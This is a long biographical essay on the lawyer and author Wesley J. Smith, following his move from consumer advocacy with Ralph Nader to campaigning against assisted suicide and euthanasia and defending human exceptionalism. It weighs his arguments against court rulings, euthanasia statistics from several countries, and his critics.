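# Wesley J. Smith: from consumer lawyer to bioethics writer at the Discovery Institute

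## Who is Wesley J. Smith, and what did he do before bioethics?

Wesley J. Smith (born 1949) is an American lawyer and author who has campaigned against assisted suicide and euthanasia since the 1990s. He chairs the Center on Human Exceptionalism at the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle, and was still writing regularly for *National Review* in December 2026. *Germany and Estonia Expand the Right to Assisted Suicide* (Smith, 2026), published on December 2, discussed court rulings in those countries. *Death on Demand Is Already Here* (Smith, 2026), published four days later, discussed the case of a healthy, grieving mother who had died at a Swiss clinic.

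Smith writes about bioethics, which is both the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences and the profession that advises on them. In assisted suicide, a person ends their own life with means that someone else, usually a doctor, knowingly supplied. In euthanasia, someone else, usually a doctor, ends a patient's life to end suffering. Smith uses the term "human exceptionalism" for the view that every human being has unique and equal moral worth simply by being human.

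Wesley J. Smith took up bioethics in middle age. He had first been a trial lawyer and then a writer of consumer books, four of them with Ralph Nader.

### The law practice and The Lawyer Book

Smith practiced law in the San Fernando Valley, the suburban north of Los Angeles, from 1976 to 1985. The 1985 date appears in author biographies such as the one at Public Discourse, which writers usually supply themselves. The 1976 date roughly fits newspaper coverage from the time. In January 1987 the reviewer in the Los Angeles Times' *Client Guide to Lawyers* called him a San Fernando Valley attorney with ten years in the courtroom. That description can be consistent with his leaving practice in 1985, since a lawyer can close a practice and keep the license. Nader, introducing Smith's first book, vouched for him as a lawyer "in good standing."

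Smith later wrote in a blog post at First Things, a magazine of religion and public life, that he "quit a successful trial practice" because he was disheartened by the rules of evidence, which kept the truth from juries almost as often as they kept out falsehoods. His fullest account of these years is a 33-minute podcast interview for the Discovery Institute, *From Ralph Nader to the Discovery Institute* (2007). He summarized it in a First Things post of the same title, where he called the decision to stop practicing painful. After he stopped practicing, by his own description, he had some very minor success as an actor in Hollywood and for a time became "a lawyer on TV" in Los Angeles.

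Smith's first book, *The lawyer book: A Nuts and Bolts Guide to Client Survival*, is much better documented. Open Library dates it to 1986, while most lists of his works give 1987. Both are probably right in a sense, since a Los Angeles Times legal columnist described the book as new in mid-January 1987. The 239-page paperback cost $7.95.

Smith argued that the client employs the lawyer and should act like an employer. He told readers to ignore relatives' recommendations and flashy Yellow Pages advertisements, work out which field of law their problem belonged to, and interview several candidates, bringing a written outline of the facts. After hiring someone, the client should send letters confirming what the lawyer had promised and by when. These letters show that the client is serious and become evidence if the client later has to sue for malpractice. A "Client's Bill of Rights" covered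 returned phone calls, copies of correspondence and detailed bills. In return, the client was to tell the lawyer the whole truth.

Smith wrote the book as comedy where he could. The bad lawyers have names like Mouthpiece A. Shyster, and he describes a deposition (testimony under oath before trial) as "civilized" hand-to-hand combat. In *Learning How to Play the Lawyer-Client Game*, the Los Angeles Times columnist thought many of the suggestions were old or common sense but liked the wit. Nader was more enthusiastic and advised readers to carry the book into the lawyer's office and present it as the terms of the relationship, though he warned that many lawyers were not ready for clients like that.

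The same publisher then released two more of Smith's handbooks, again with "nuts and bolts" in the subtitles: *The Doctor Book* (1988), which promised "patient power," and *The Senior Citizen's Handbook* (1989). *The Doctor Book* was Smith's first book about medicine, and he wrote it as a consumer advocate.

### The first three books with Nader

Nader was by then the best-known consumer advocate in the United States. He had become famous in the 1960s for challenging the car industry over safety, and in 1971 he founded the advocacy group Public Citizen. Under his direction, teams of young investigators, whom the press called Nader's Raiders, wrote many books about federal agencies and big business. Smith has said that The Lawyer Book led to his meeting Nader, whom he called "my hero."

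*Winning the Insurance Game* (1990), their first joint book, was a guide for policyholders dealing with insurance companies. They wrote it with J. Robert Hunter, an actuary who had once run the federal flood insurance program. *The Frugal Shopper* (1991) applied the same approach to everyday spending. Like *The Lawyer Book*, both help the reader get a better deal by knowing more than the seller expects.

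That remedy does not work for air travel, because a passenger cannot inspect an aircraft or bargain over its maintenance. *Collision Course: The Truth About Airline Safety* (1993) therefore targeted an institution, with which both the fault and any cure lay. A list at EPFL, a Swiss university, of Nader's investigations pairs the book with the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines.

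### No Contest

Random House published *No Contest: Corporate Lawyers and the Perversion of Justice in America* on October 1, 1996. In it, Smith again wrote about his own profession, this time focusing on its most powerful members.

In *No Contest* (1996), Nader and Smith accept that a lawyer must defend a client zealously. According to Kirkus Reviews, they object that "power lawyers" at the largest firms use this duty to excuse almost anything. An injured person usually has a lawyer from a small firm. The corporation on the other side can afford to delay the trial for years, destroy documents, or bring a harassing suit of its own, and it may find all of this cheaper than repairing the product. One of their examples is General Motors, which fought each lawsuit over exploding fuel tanks in some of its pickup trucks and, by their account, did not fix the defect, leaving every later buyer of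 the truck at risk.

Confidential settlements show the mechanism most clearly. Someone is hurt and sues, and the plaintiff's lawyer obtains the company's internal documents about the hazard. The company offers money on condition that the plaintiff keeps quiet about the case and the evidence. The plaintiff signs because there are medical bills to pay and a trial might go badly. Other people who use the product don't learn of the danger, and the next victim's lawyer has to find the same evidence again.

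Nader's newspaper column *Gag Orders* described the case of Barbara Arbuckle. Two laboratories had misread her Pap smear (a screening test for cervical cancer), which delayed the detection of her cancer. She settled with both laboratories and had to promise not to name them publicly or disclose what her lawyer had gathered, so other women had no way of knowing which laboratories to avoid. At 27 she testified before legislators in Washington state, who were considering a bill against such agreements. "Lives would be saved if people knew," she told them.

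Companies will pay for a plaintiff's silence, so a ban on secret settlements may leave some plaintiffs with a smaller settlement or none. Reformers have to argue that the danger to other people outweighs that loss, which is easier to believe when the case involves a defective fuel tank than when it is a private dispute over money.

The book criticized lawyers from both political camps. Lloyd Cutler, a founding partner of a leading Washington firm, had been White House counsel to President Clinton, a Democrat. Kenneth Starr was a conservative Republican who was then investigating Clinton as independent counsel in the Whitewater affair. According to a passage in OnTheIssues' *Ralph Nader on Government Reform*, Starr earned $1.1 million from his law firm in 1994, when he spent five months as independent counsel. Nader and Smith found his corporate ties more troubling than his party loyalties.

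Nader and Smith mostly proposed changes to rules. Judges can refuse to approve secret settlements, and some states had begun to pass laws against them. According to Publishers Weekly's notice of *No Contest*, the American Bar Association recommended that non-lawyers make up a third of state ethics boards, but the states mostly ignored this advice. Nader and Smith also proposed a duty on lawyers to report corporate misconduct, more public disclosure of how corporate lawsuits end, and free legal work for the poor, according to the headings in OnTheIssues' excerpts from the book. They opposed what they called "tort deform," the "tort reform" bills then before Congress, which would have limited what injured people could recover from manufacturers.

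Reviewers disagreed about the book, though not neatly along political lines. Kirkus gave it a starred review and called it brilliantly constructed. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found it "rambling but important" and complained that the authors never admit that the injury-lawsuit system needs some reform, for instance where it distorts medical care. A lawyers' journal ran a favorable review, *Book Review No Contest*, by a self-described economic libertarian and constitutional conservative who agreed that law students should have to read the book. This reviewer placed both authors on the "liberal/ socialist side" of politics and introduced Smith as the lesser-known of the two, a fair indication of his public standing at the time.

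The harshest review came from Reeves (1997), a corporate attorney in Norfolk, Virginia. *Nader Takes One-Sided Swipe at Corporate Lawyers* points out that "corporate lawyer" normally means a business lawyer who stays out of court, whereas Nader and Smith use it for anyone who defends big business against injury claims. In their most notorious example of document destruction, the victim was also a corporation, yet they call only the other side's attorneys corporate lawyers. Reeves also objected that they list the defense firms' profits without questioning the multimillion-dollar fees that plaintiffs' lawyers take as a share of winnings. He granted that much of their criticism of tort reform was right, but recommended more balanced books, including *A Nation Under Lawyers* by the Harvard professor Mary Ann Glendon. Glendon had herself praised *No Contest*, and her endorsement appears on Penguin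 Random House's page for the paperback (1998).

Reeves has a point about the choice of villains, but it does little to weaken the argument about secrecy, which holds whichever side's lawyers behave worse. If anything, Nader and Smith blame too few people, because a secret settlement also needs the signature of the plaintiff, who usually signs on the advice of a lawyer who takes a share of the money.

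### The 1996 campaign, and Smith's account of his motives

The book appeared five weeks before a presidential election in which Nader was a candidate. According to a chronology by the Green Party of California, 47 activists in the state had written to him in November 1995 asking him to enter the party's primary there, and he announced later that month that he would. The national Green Party convention took place at the University of California, Los Angeles, on August 19, 1996, with Winona LaDuke as his running mate. The campaign was deliberately very small. Martin (1996), in *Nader campaign stresses civic responsibility*, a report in the UCLA student newspaper, wrote that Nader was running on $5,000 of his own money and accepting no contributions. He received less than one percent of the vote.

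Smith traveled with Nader during the campaign. Mark O'Brien, a journalist and friend who interviewed Smith in July 1998, wrote that he told great stories about serving as Nader's "one-man entourage." This is Smith's own account, reported secondhand, but it is plausible because a campaign with $5,000 could hardly have paid for a larger entourage. By the time of the interview, the death of his friend Frances had also turned Smith against assisted suicide, and O'Brien mainly wanted to talk to him about that.

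In the 2007 interview, Smith named three men who had influenced his path. He said John F. Kennedy's "power of idealism" had interested him in public policy, Martin Luther King had impressed on him the call to human equality, and Nader had proved that "a single man" could make a difference. He described his work with Nader as more political and his later work as more cultural, but said both shared the theme of "the importance of being human." He had not planned this and saw the pattern only in hindsight, he said.

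Smith gave this account from memory to an interviewer from the Discovery Institute, and the interview's title presents the institute as his destination, so he had reason to see continuity in his life. But part of the account is supported by what he told O'Brien nine years earlier. He described a split between a Left of King and Nader, which protects vulnerable people and believes in community, and a "radical-individualist" Left that equates freedom with personal license. He clearly counted himself with the first. When O'Brien mentioned that people had accused him of speaking for the religious Right, Smith found it funny, "because I am a colleague of Ralph Nader."

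## Why did he turn to campaigning against assisted suicide?

Smith began campaigning against assisted suicide after a friend killed herself and he found writings among her papers that he believed had encouraged her. Nearly everything known about this comes from Smith. But he first told the story in a national magazine within eight months of her death, and his later versions mostly add to it without changing it.

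### Frances and the Newsweek essay

Smith's friend Frances died in November 1992, at 76. In *The Whispers of Strangers*, an essay in Newsweek's June 28 issue, Smith (1993) described her as lucid and involved but unhappy. She had chronic leukemia, a painful nerve condition and family troubles, and was facing a hip replacement. None of this was about to kill her, and Smith thought she probably had years left. She had talked about suicide for a long time and kept returning to the idea, even though her closest friends, including Smith, repeatedly talked her out of it.

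After Frances died, her executor sent Smith some of her possessions, including a file she had kept on suicide. It was full of publications from the Hemlock Society, a right-to-die group she belonged to. She had highlighted passages in yellow and reread some pages until they were worn. The file contained practical instructions and stories of "good" suicides at which friends gathered to say a loving goodbye. Smith recognized her arguments in them. Shortly before she died, Frances had invited friends to a gathering like these. When they refused, she told them she had changed her mind, then paid a distant relative $5,000 to be with her.

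The "whisperers" of Smith's title are the people who wrote this material. He had no doubt that they were a major influence on Frances. The file is good evidence of where she found her language, but weaker evidence that the reading caused her death, since someone already drawn to suicide may well collect articles that approve of it.

In the essay, Smith also predicted that society would descend by "small steps." People would first promote suicide as a virtue, then accept mercy killing of the terminally ill, and then accept the killing of people without a good "quality" of life, perhaps with organ harvesting as a bonus for society. He had not yet studied the subject, and he said in *Two Wesley J. Smith Blasts from the Past* that these paragraphs came less from research than from "projecting out and connecting dots."

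### The letters and the Task Force

Smith had meant the essay to be his only piece on assisted suicide and had not expected it to be controversial. Then he received a thick bundle of hostile letters. As he recalled in the First Things post *“The Whispers of Strangers,” or How I Got Myself Into This Mess*, some writers called him Torquemada, after the Spanish inquisitor, and wished him cancer and years of agony. Others told him that euthanasia was noble and that assisted suicide was the future. "What happened to my culture," he remembered thinking, "and where was I when it happened?"

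Meanwhile the International Anti-Euthanasia Task Force, a campaign group in Steubenville, Ohio, had asked to reprint the essay in its newsletter. In another post, at First Things (2005), he wrote that the group then began sending him information and that he grew more alarmed as he learned more. He also read *Deadly Compassion* by Rita Marker of the Task Force. It tells the story of Ann Wickett, who had helped Derek Humphry run the Hemlock Society. Wickett turned to Marker when she was ill and in despair, and later killed herself.

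Smith has written that Marker and the Task Force "recruited" him. But in *Euthanasia Foe Says 'Tide Is Turning'*, Hemmings's interview with him for the National Catholic Register, he said that he had phoned Marker and told her he had skills she could use. Both can be true, since the Task Force contacted him first and he seems to have volunteered for the work. He became its attorney and consultant and still held that position when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in 2006. By then it was called the International Task Force on Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide, and it later became the Patients Rights Council.

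He may remember these events as closer together than they were. In the post about the letters, he says Frances died while he was writing *No Contest*, but that book came out almost four years after her death, and another book with Nader appeared in between. For several years he worked with Nader while also writing against assisted suicide. In 1995, for example, the New York Times published his article "Depressed? Don't Go See Kevorkian," about Jack Kevorkian, the Michigan doctor who had become famous for helping people die.

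### The brief in Washington v. Glucksberg

Smith soon put his legal training to use. In 1994, four doctors, three gravely ill patients and a nonprofit organization challenged a Washington state law that made it a felony to help someone commit suicide. They argued that a mentally competent, terminally ill adult has a constitutional right to a doctor's help in dying, and they won on appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Compassion in Dying v. State of Washington* (1996). Smith represented the Task Force, which took part in the appeal as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider that offers the court arguments. When the state took the case to the Supreme Court, he filed a brief for the Task Force there too.

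In *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to uphold Washington State's ban on assisted suicide. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Constitution protects liberties it doesn't list only if they are deeply rooted in the country's history. Assisted suicide didn't qualify, because Anglo-American law had punished or disapproved of it for more than 700 years. The state therefore had to show only that its ban was rationally related to a legitimate interest, which is an easy test to pass.

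Several of the interests that Rehnquist accepted are also themes in Smith's work. The lower court had called the worry that disadvantaged people might feel pressure to die "ludicrous on its face." Rehnquist took it seriously, and added that many patients might choose death to spare their families the cost of care. He also agreed that "the case for a slippery slope has been made out." It is hard to credit Smith with any of this, because more than sixty groups and individuals filed briefs. Rehnquist's footnote on the slippery slope cites briefs from the federal government, the disability group Not Dead Yet and a group of bioethics professors, but not the Task Force's.

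The ruling left states free to ban or permit assisted suicide. Candilis and Appelbaum noted in a psychiatry and law journal that the Court had returned the question to the states without ruling out a later challenge. A critic of the decision, writing in The New York Review of Books, called the unanimous vote deceptive because five of the six justices who wrote opinions had not rejected in principle a right to assisted suicide.

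### The argument of Forced Exit

Smith set out his full case in *Forced Exit: The Slippery Slope from Assisted Suicide to Legalized Murder*, published in the same year as the ruling and later revised. He argues that accepting one practice will lead, by steps, to accepting others that its supporters now reject. He explained the steps in his 1998 interview with O'Brien, who used an iron lung, belonged to Not Dead Yet and told his readers that he could hardly be neutral.

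The chain starts with the reason for allowing the first case. If killing is good because it ends the suffering of a dying patient, then it will eventually seem good for others who suffer, including people who may suffer for much longer. Attitudes to the rules then change. Once people regard the killing as a benefit, Smith told O'Brien, they see the guidelines "no longer... as protections, but as obstructions." His example was Australia's Northern Territory, where assisted suicide was briefly legal and four people died under the law. One of them needed four weeks to complete the required steps, and some supporters immediately called for looser rules. (Four weeks is a long time for someone who is dying, so the complaint need not have come from any change in moral outlook.)

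The last link in Smith's argument was money, and here he still sounded like Nader's co-author. Health maintenance organizations, the "managed care" insurers then spreading across the United States, profit by spending less on patients. Smith said that some limited doctors to twelve minutes with each patient, and that cost-cutting bonuses sometimes made up 25 to 30 percent of a doctor's income. "And what 'treatment' would be cheaper than assisted suicide?" he asked. By his account, one Oregon insurer with a hospice benefit of only $1,000 had announced that it would pay for assisted suicide. He told Hemmings more simply that the drugs cost $35, while proper care might cost $35,000.

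*No Contest* describes a manufacturer that fights lawsuits because that is cheaper than repairing the product. The interview describes an insurer with a similar incentive to let a patient die, and patients with the least money or the greatest need for care are most at risk. In *Testimony of Wesley J. Smith*, Smith (2006) still introduced himself to the senators as a "lawyer, author, and consumer advocate."

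The profit motive is real, but it does not explain where assisted dying has become common. Canada and the Netherlands have universal health coverage, and their rates of assisted dying are now far higher than Oregon's. Smith anticipated part of this objection when he told O'Brien that governments paying for care would face the same temptation.

The politics he described in the interview also fit his consumer work. He sided with the Left of King and Nader, and told O'Brien, "I am not a libertarian." He said libertarians see society as separate trees, while he sees a forest. The law does not let people sell themselves into slavery, even willingly, because a market in slaves would degrade everyone and would tempt the desperate. He thought the same reasoning applied to assisted suicide. He admitted that conservative newspapers had received him better than liberal ones, and blamed this on liberals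 who took up a cause because the religious Right opposed it.

### Did Dutch doctors kill 6,000 people without request?

Smith's main evidence in 1998 came from the Netherlands, where doctors who followed certain guidelines could perform euthanasia without prosecution. He told O'Brien that in 1990 doctors there had ended the lives of 6,000 patients who had not requested it. According to a parenthesis in the printed interview, the figure includes patients who were intentionally given massive overdoses of morphine.

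The number comes from a Dutch government survey. Rehnquist also cited the survey in *Glucksberg*, taking his figures from a report for a House subcommittee. The survey found 2,300 cases of euthanasia at the patient's request, 400 assisted suicides and more than 1,000 cases of euthanasia without an explicit request. According to the Court's summary, it also found 4,941 cases in which doctors gave lethal overdoses of morphine without the patient's explicit consent. The last two figures add up to about 6,000.

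The morphine cases make up five-sixths of Smith's total, and whether they belong there depends on what the doctors intended. A doctor may raise the dose to control a dying patient's pain, knowing that it could also shorten life. Smith insisted to O'Brien that such a death is not euthanasia but an unwanted side effect, like a death during heart surgery. By that standard, he can count the 4,941 cases only if the doctors gave the morphine in order to kill. The Court's wording supports him to some extent, but Justice David Souter, in a separate opinion excerpted by the National Constitution Center, wrote of a "substantial dispute" about what the Dutch experience shows.

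The total is about 4.6 percent of the 130,000 deaths a year that Smith mentioned if the morphine cases are included, and about 0.8 percent if they are not. I would rest his case on the lower figure. It is bad enough that a thousand people died this way in one year, in a system that was supposed to depend on the patient's request. But neither figure shows a slippery slope, because a count from a single year can't show whether such deaths had become more common since doctors began practicing euthanasia openly.

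### The 1993 forecast and the record since

In the post about the hostile letters, Smith called all of his forecast "true or well on the way," pointing out that Kevorkian had removed the kidneys of a man he had helped to die. The official figures are a better test, and they vary widely from place to place.

Dutch law now requires that the patient's suffering be hopeless and unbearable, that no reasonable alternative exist and that the request be voluntary and well considered. The patient does not have to be terminally ill. Doctors reported 10,341 cases in 2025, or 6 percent of all deaths, according to *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, the regional committees that review each case. Over 85 percent of the patients had common physical conditions such as cancer, according to NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year* (2026), while 174 had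 mental disorders, 499 had dementia and 475 had a combination of conditions of old age. Those last three groups make up about a ninth of the total, and many of the people in them were presumably not close to death.

This is roughly the third of Smith's small steps, but with an important difference, since Dutch law still requires a request. The hardest cases are the 11 dementia patients who could no longer make one, for whom the law accepts an earlier written request. The committees found that doctors had broken the rules of care in seven cases. Their report also has a section on organ donation after euthanasia, so that part of the forecast had some basis, although donation is different from "harvesting."

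Den Exter (2025), in *Euthanasia Review Report*, wrote that the Dutch euthanasia law was initially aimed at physical suffering and that its scope had gradually widened. But cases based on mental disorder fell by about a fifth in 2025, which would be unexpected if this widening were unstoppable.

Canada fits Smith's forecast best. In June 2016 it legalized "medical assistance in dying," which covers both assisted suicide and euthanasia. There were 1,018 such deaths in the rest of that year, according to *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning* (Vachon, 2026), a critical commentary. In 2024 there were 16,499, about 5 percent of all deaths, according to *Most assisted deaths in Canada come after cancer diagnosis, annual report finds* (The Canadian Press, 2025), and those were still the newest official figures in June 2026. In 2021 Parliament had extended the law to people whose natural death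 was not reasonably foreseeable. They accounted for only 4.4 percent of assisted deaths in 2024, or a little over 700 people. But Schadenberg, who runs a group opposed to the practice, calculated that their number had grown by 17 percent in a year (*Health Canada 2024 report indicates that 16,499 people died by euthanasia*, 2025). The total grew by about 7 percent, more slowly than before.

Canada next planned to extend assisted death to people whose only condition is mental illness, but the government has postponed the change three times. On October 27, 2026, it introduced a bill to exclude these patients indefinitely (The Canadian Press, *Canada Bill Would Ban MAID for Mental Illness, Allow Advance Requests*, 2026). Magennis and Carlson, who support wider access, complained in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* (2026) that a temporary exclusion was becoming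 permanent. Yet the same bill would let people with conditions such as dementia make an advance request for an assisted death to take place after they lose the capacity to consent. If Parliament doesn't change the law before March 17, 2027, people with mental illness alone will become eligible on that date.

The forecast has held up worst in Oregon. The state's law still covers only terminally ill patients, who must take the medication themselves, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *2025 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2026). Euthanasia remains illegal there, although Smith told O'Brien that assisted suicide was "a bridge" to it. Doctors wrote 637 prescriptions in 2025, up from 609. The published count of deaths under the law was 400, compared with 421 the year before, though late death certificates may raise it. Even Sadler, writing for Oregon Right to Life in *Lethal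 Drug Prescriptions Rose Another 4% in 2025*, put the share at about one in 100 deaths in the state. Oregon dropped its residency requirement in 2023, and prescriptions rose by about 29 percent that year, but the change did not extend the law to people with other conditions.

Smith's forecast has partly come true in two countries, but it is not inevitable, because it has not come true in Oregon after almost three decades of legal assisted suicide.

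### The supporters' reply, and Smith's answer

Supporters of legal assisted dying can accept most of these figures and still reject the conclusion. In a brief in *Glucksberg*, Dworkin, Scanlon, Thomson and other philosophers argued that people have a right to make for themselves "the most intimate and personal choices a person may make in a lifetime." On this view, extending the law to patients with years of suffering ahead of them corrects an unfair exclusion and is not evidence of a slippery slope. The coordinating chair of the Dutch Regional Euthanasia Review Committees explained the growing numbers in a similar way, saying that views of patients' autonomy had changed and that the law allowed for this.

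In the companion case from New York, the American Civil Liberties Union also argued that states already let dying patients refuse life support and receive large, even lethal, doses of pain medication. Greedy relatives and tired doctors could abuse these practices too, it said, but states regulate them rather than ban them. I think this is the strongest reply to Smith, because his fears about pressure and cost apply just as much to turning off a ventilator.

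Smith says he opposes assisted suicide because the choice to die is often less free than it looks. He told O'Brien that many people who ask to die are depressed or in pain that doctors have failed to treat, so offering them death makes up for bad care by killing the patient. As a hospice volunteer, he had made weekly visits for nearly twenty months to a man named Bob, who had ALS, a fatal disease that causes paralysis. Bob said he would have gone to Kevorkian after his diagnosis if he could. He later recovered from his depression, collected art, watched his three children grow and called that period the best years of his life.

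In December 2026, Smith responded to the slogan "my life, my choice," which a grieving mother who died in Switzerland had used. "That could be said about all suicidal people," he wrote, and he called terminal illness "just the entry point." In a column four days earlier, he had cited the highest courts of Germany and Estonia, which he said recognize a right to assisted suicide regardless of health. The Estonian case ended in the acquittal of a retired man who lectures on economics and has no medical training.

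These examples are a problem for anyone who defends assisted suicide on grounds of autonomy alone, since healthy adults have autonomy too. But they are poor evidence for an "entry point," because none of the three countries started with a law for the terminally ill and then loosened it. Most supporters in the United States defend assisted suicide only for people who are already dying. To argue against them, Smith must claim both that this limit will not hold and that cases like Bob's outweigh those of patients whose pain no doctor can relieve and who do not change their minds.

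## How did he come to defend human exceptionalism at the Discovery Institute?

Smith's early case against assisted suicide was mostly about pressure on sick people from money, family and bad medicine. Around 2000 he began to attribute these dangers to a deeper mistake, the belief that a human life has to earn its value. Over the next fifteen years he found the same mistake behind cloning, animal rights and parts of environmentalism, and human exceptionalism became his answer to all of them.

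### Culture of Death and personhood theory

Smith published *Culture of Death: The Assault on Medical Ethics in America* in 2000 or 2001; lists disagree on the year. He dedicated it to Nader, but this time he attacked a different powerful profession, bioethics.

Smith does not reject all of bioethics. In BioEdge's *Dissecting the age of ‘do harm’ medicine*, an interview about the 2016 revision, he praised the theologian Paul Ramsey, whose idea of the "patient as a person" helped establish the right to refuse unwanted treatment. He said that Joseph Fletcher then "poisoned the field" and that Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher at Princeton, popularized what Smith calls personhood theory.

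On this theory, moral standing depends on capacities such as self-awareness, not on membership of the human species. Smith notes in his First Things essay *In Defense of Human Exceptionalism* that a person in this sense could be an "animal, human, space alien, or machine." Embryos, fetuses and newborns would not qualify because they don't yet have these capacities, and neither would people with the worst brain injuries, who have lost them. In *The Human Exceptionalist*, a 2009 interview in Salvo, Smith said that writers in bioethics had proposed taking away the right to life of these "nonpersons" or using them as a natural resource for organs and experiments.

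Smith traces this thinking to eugenics, the movement to breed better human beings. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he describes the sterilization laws that began in Indiana in 1907 and eventually spread to nearly thirty states. He also discusses a 1920 German book by Karl Binding and Alfred Hoche, who wanted the law to let doctors kill "incurable idiots," comatose patients and the dying. The review links their phrase "life unworthy of life" to today's "futile care" theory, which concerns treatment with little or no chance of restoring a decent life.

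The Claremont reviewer, who had trained in medicine, admired the book but called it "a lawyer's one-sided argument." Surgery and electric shocks hurt patients whom nobody can save, and Smith did not acknowledge that someone has to pay for these treatments. The comparison with Binding and Hoche also needs to distinguish between a doctor stopping a treatment because it no longer works, which implies nothing about the patient's worth, and a doctor stopping an effective treatment because the patient's life seems too poor to prolong.

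The revised edition, subtitled *The Age of "Do Harm" Medicine*, covers more countries. Smith told BioEdge that Belgium now combined euthanasia with organ harvesting, including from people with mental illness. He also objected to proposals to drop the dead donor rule, under which surgeons may take vital organs only from people who have died. But he said that transplant medicine remained "a generally moral and ethical enterprise," thanks largely to public scrutiny.

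Smith says that most bioethicists are utilitarian, "either explicitly or in outcomes," unless they have a label such as "conservative" or "Catholic" in front of their title. This claim is hard to test, and the exception is large. The President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body under President George W. Bush, published a chapter arguing that every human being has full moral worth, including embryos and people with severe cognitive impairments. Smith admired the council's first head, Leon Kass.

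### Terri Schiavo

Terri Schiavo was a Florida woman who collapsed in 1990 and suffered severe brain damage. Doctors diagnosed a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient is awake at times but has no awareness. Her husband, who was her guardian, asked a court for permission to remove her feeding tube, and her parents fought him for years. She died on March 31, 2005, thirteen days after doctors removed the tube for the last time. Smith wrote about the case often, and *The Weekly Standard* published his article "The Legacy of Terri Schiavo" less than two weeks after her death.

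For Smith, Schiavo was the clearest example of the consequences of personhood theory. If self-awareness makes someone a person, and Schiavo had permanently lost it, then she was no longer a person with a claim to protection. He told Salvo that people like her "are also deemed nonpersons." In a 2010 interview with Catholic World Report, he said that Singer had once suggested using people in a persistent vegetative state instead of chimpanzees to develop a hepatitis vaccine. If worth comes simply from being human, then Schiavo was a disabled woman with the same claim to care as anyone else, whatever her diagnosis.

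But the Florida courts ruled on her wishes, not on whether she was a person. They found clear and convincing evidence that she would not have wanted to live this way, so they applied the right to refuse treatment that Smith himself praises. That evidence was the weak point of the case, because she had left no written instructions. Someone who believes in equal human worth could accept the removal of the tube if the evidence were good enough, and a follower of Singer could have left it in place because her parents wanted to care for her. Personhood theory may still help explain why some commentators found her death easy to accept.

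### From patients to embryos, animals and rivers

Smith says a Canadian student made him widen his subject. In about 2002 he spoke to a high-school honors class, and afterwards a girl asked whether he was saying that a human being has greater value than a bunny. He said yes, and she replied that they are equal because both can suffer.

He has told the story at least twice, each time describing a different effect on his work. In 2010 he said it gave him the idea for his book on animal rights. In a 2019 National Catholic Register interview, *Patients’ Rights Advocate Wesley J. Smith*, he said it "hit me like a thunderclap" and persuaded him to write about what it means to be human. Soon afterwards he began to use the term "human exceptionalism." He told Salvo that he may have coined it, but ten years later he said he was not claiming credit.

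*Consumer's Guide to a Brave New World*, dated 2005 in lists of his works, applied the premise to cloning and biotechnology. Research cloning creates a human embryo and then destroys it for its cells. This kills someone if every human being counts equally from the embryo onward, but wrongs nobody if moral standing requires self-awareness. In a 2006 article for the Center for Bioethics and Culture, a group he advised, Smith warned that personhood theory could also lead to "cloned fetal farming."

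Smith turned to animals in *A Rat Is a Pig Is a Dog Is a Boy* (2010). The title comes from Ingrid Newkirk, the head of the campaign group PETA, who had said there is no rational basis for giving human beings special rights. Smith supports animal welfare, which means humans may use animals but have a duty to treat them humanely. He distinguishes this from animal rights, which, as he defines it, would end all use of animals, including pets and livestock.

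He told Catholic World Report that animals can't have rights because they can't have duties. If animals had rights, only humans would have to respect them, since a lion can't understand that it owes anything to a zebra. He added that animal rights activists prove his point by asking people to give up large benefits for other species, because only a moral species could consider such a sacrifice.

*The War on Humans* (2014) criticized radical environmentalists, who in Smith's view treat humanity as a disease of the planet. Some also want legal rights for things that can't feel. His examples over the years include Ecuador, whose constitution gives rights to nature, and later campaigns for the rights of forests and Antarctica. He told Salvo that Ecuador had made nature "coequal with humans." His claim goes too far, because a legal right does not imply equal moral worth. Corporations have legal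 rights too, and rights for a river may just let someone take a polluter to court.

Smith presents all of these as parts of one attack on human worth, but they would treat the same people very differently. The Canadian student's test was the ability to suffer, which newborn babies and most people with severe mental disabilities have. A test of self-awareness would exclude many of them. An embryo and a patient in a vegetative state fail both tests. So the animal rights movement is a much smaller threat to disabled people than personhood theory, unless its success weakens the general belief that humans matter more than animals.

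In *Just Another Animal* (2026), a review of the book *The Arrogant Ape*, Smith warned that people who come to think of themselves as mere animals will behave like animals.

### The argument, and the people it seems to leave out

Smith (2012) set out his reasoning in four steps for a symposium in the *Human Life Review*, an anti-abortion journal:

1. Humans have unique capacities, such as moral agency, creativity and rationality.
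2. These are moral attributes and not merely biological ones. (Opposable thumbs, he told the National Catholic Register, don't give us unique value.)
3. Our uniqueness in these respects justifies human exceptionalism.
4. This opens the discussion of why humans alone have rights and duties.

The third step needs more support than he gives it. A species can have a unique capacity, even an admirable one, without its members being worth more. Smith mostly supports this step by describing what would happen if people stopped believing in human exceptionalism. He relies on the philosopher Mortimer Adler, who argued that if humans differ from animals only in degree, then humans also differ from one another in degree, and some people may be further above other people than those people are above animals. "Superior" people could then justify enslaving "inferior" ones with the reasons we now give for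 using cattle.

Adler's argument gives people a reason to keep the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. The belief also doesn't guarantee good behavior, since many slaveholding societies were sure that humans ranked above animals.

There is also a familiar objection about babies and people with severe mental disabilities. Smith wrote in *The Case for Human Exceptionalism* that moral value "need not be earned by possessing talents, traits, or characteristics," but his four steps begin with traits, none of which a newborn has.

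The philosopher Jean Kazez pressed this point in her review of his animal rights book. One could say that a baby has the potential for morality, but a five-year-old has the potential to turn eighteen and still can't vote. Some people are so impaired that they lack even the potential for morality.

Smith replies, borrowing from the philosopher Carl Cohen, that morality belongs to the "intrinsic nature" of human beings. On this view, a person's worth comes from the kind of being they are, so nobody has to test the individual. Kazez (2010), in *A Rat is a Pig is a Dog is a Boy*, answered that this makes morality a "very spooky property" with no connection to how an organism works. She gave the example of a baby with anencephaly, born without most of its brain, and asked whether doctors would have to keep it alive whatever the parents wished.

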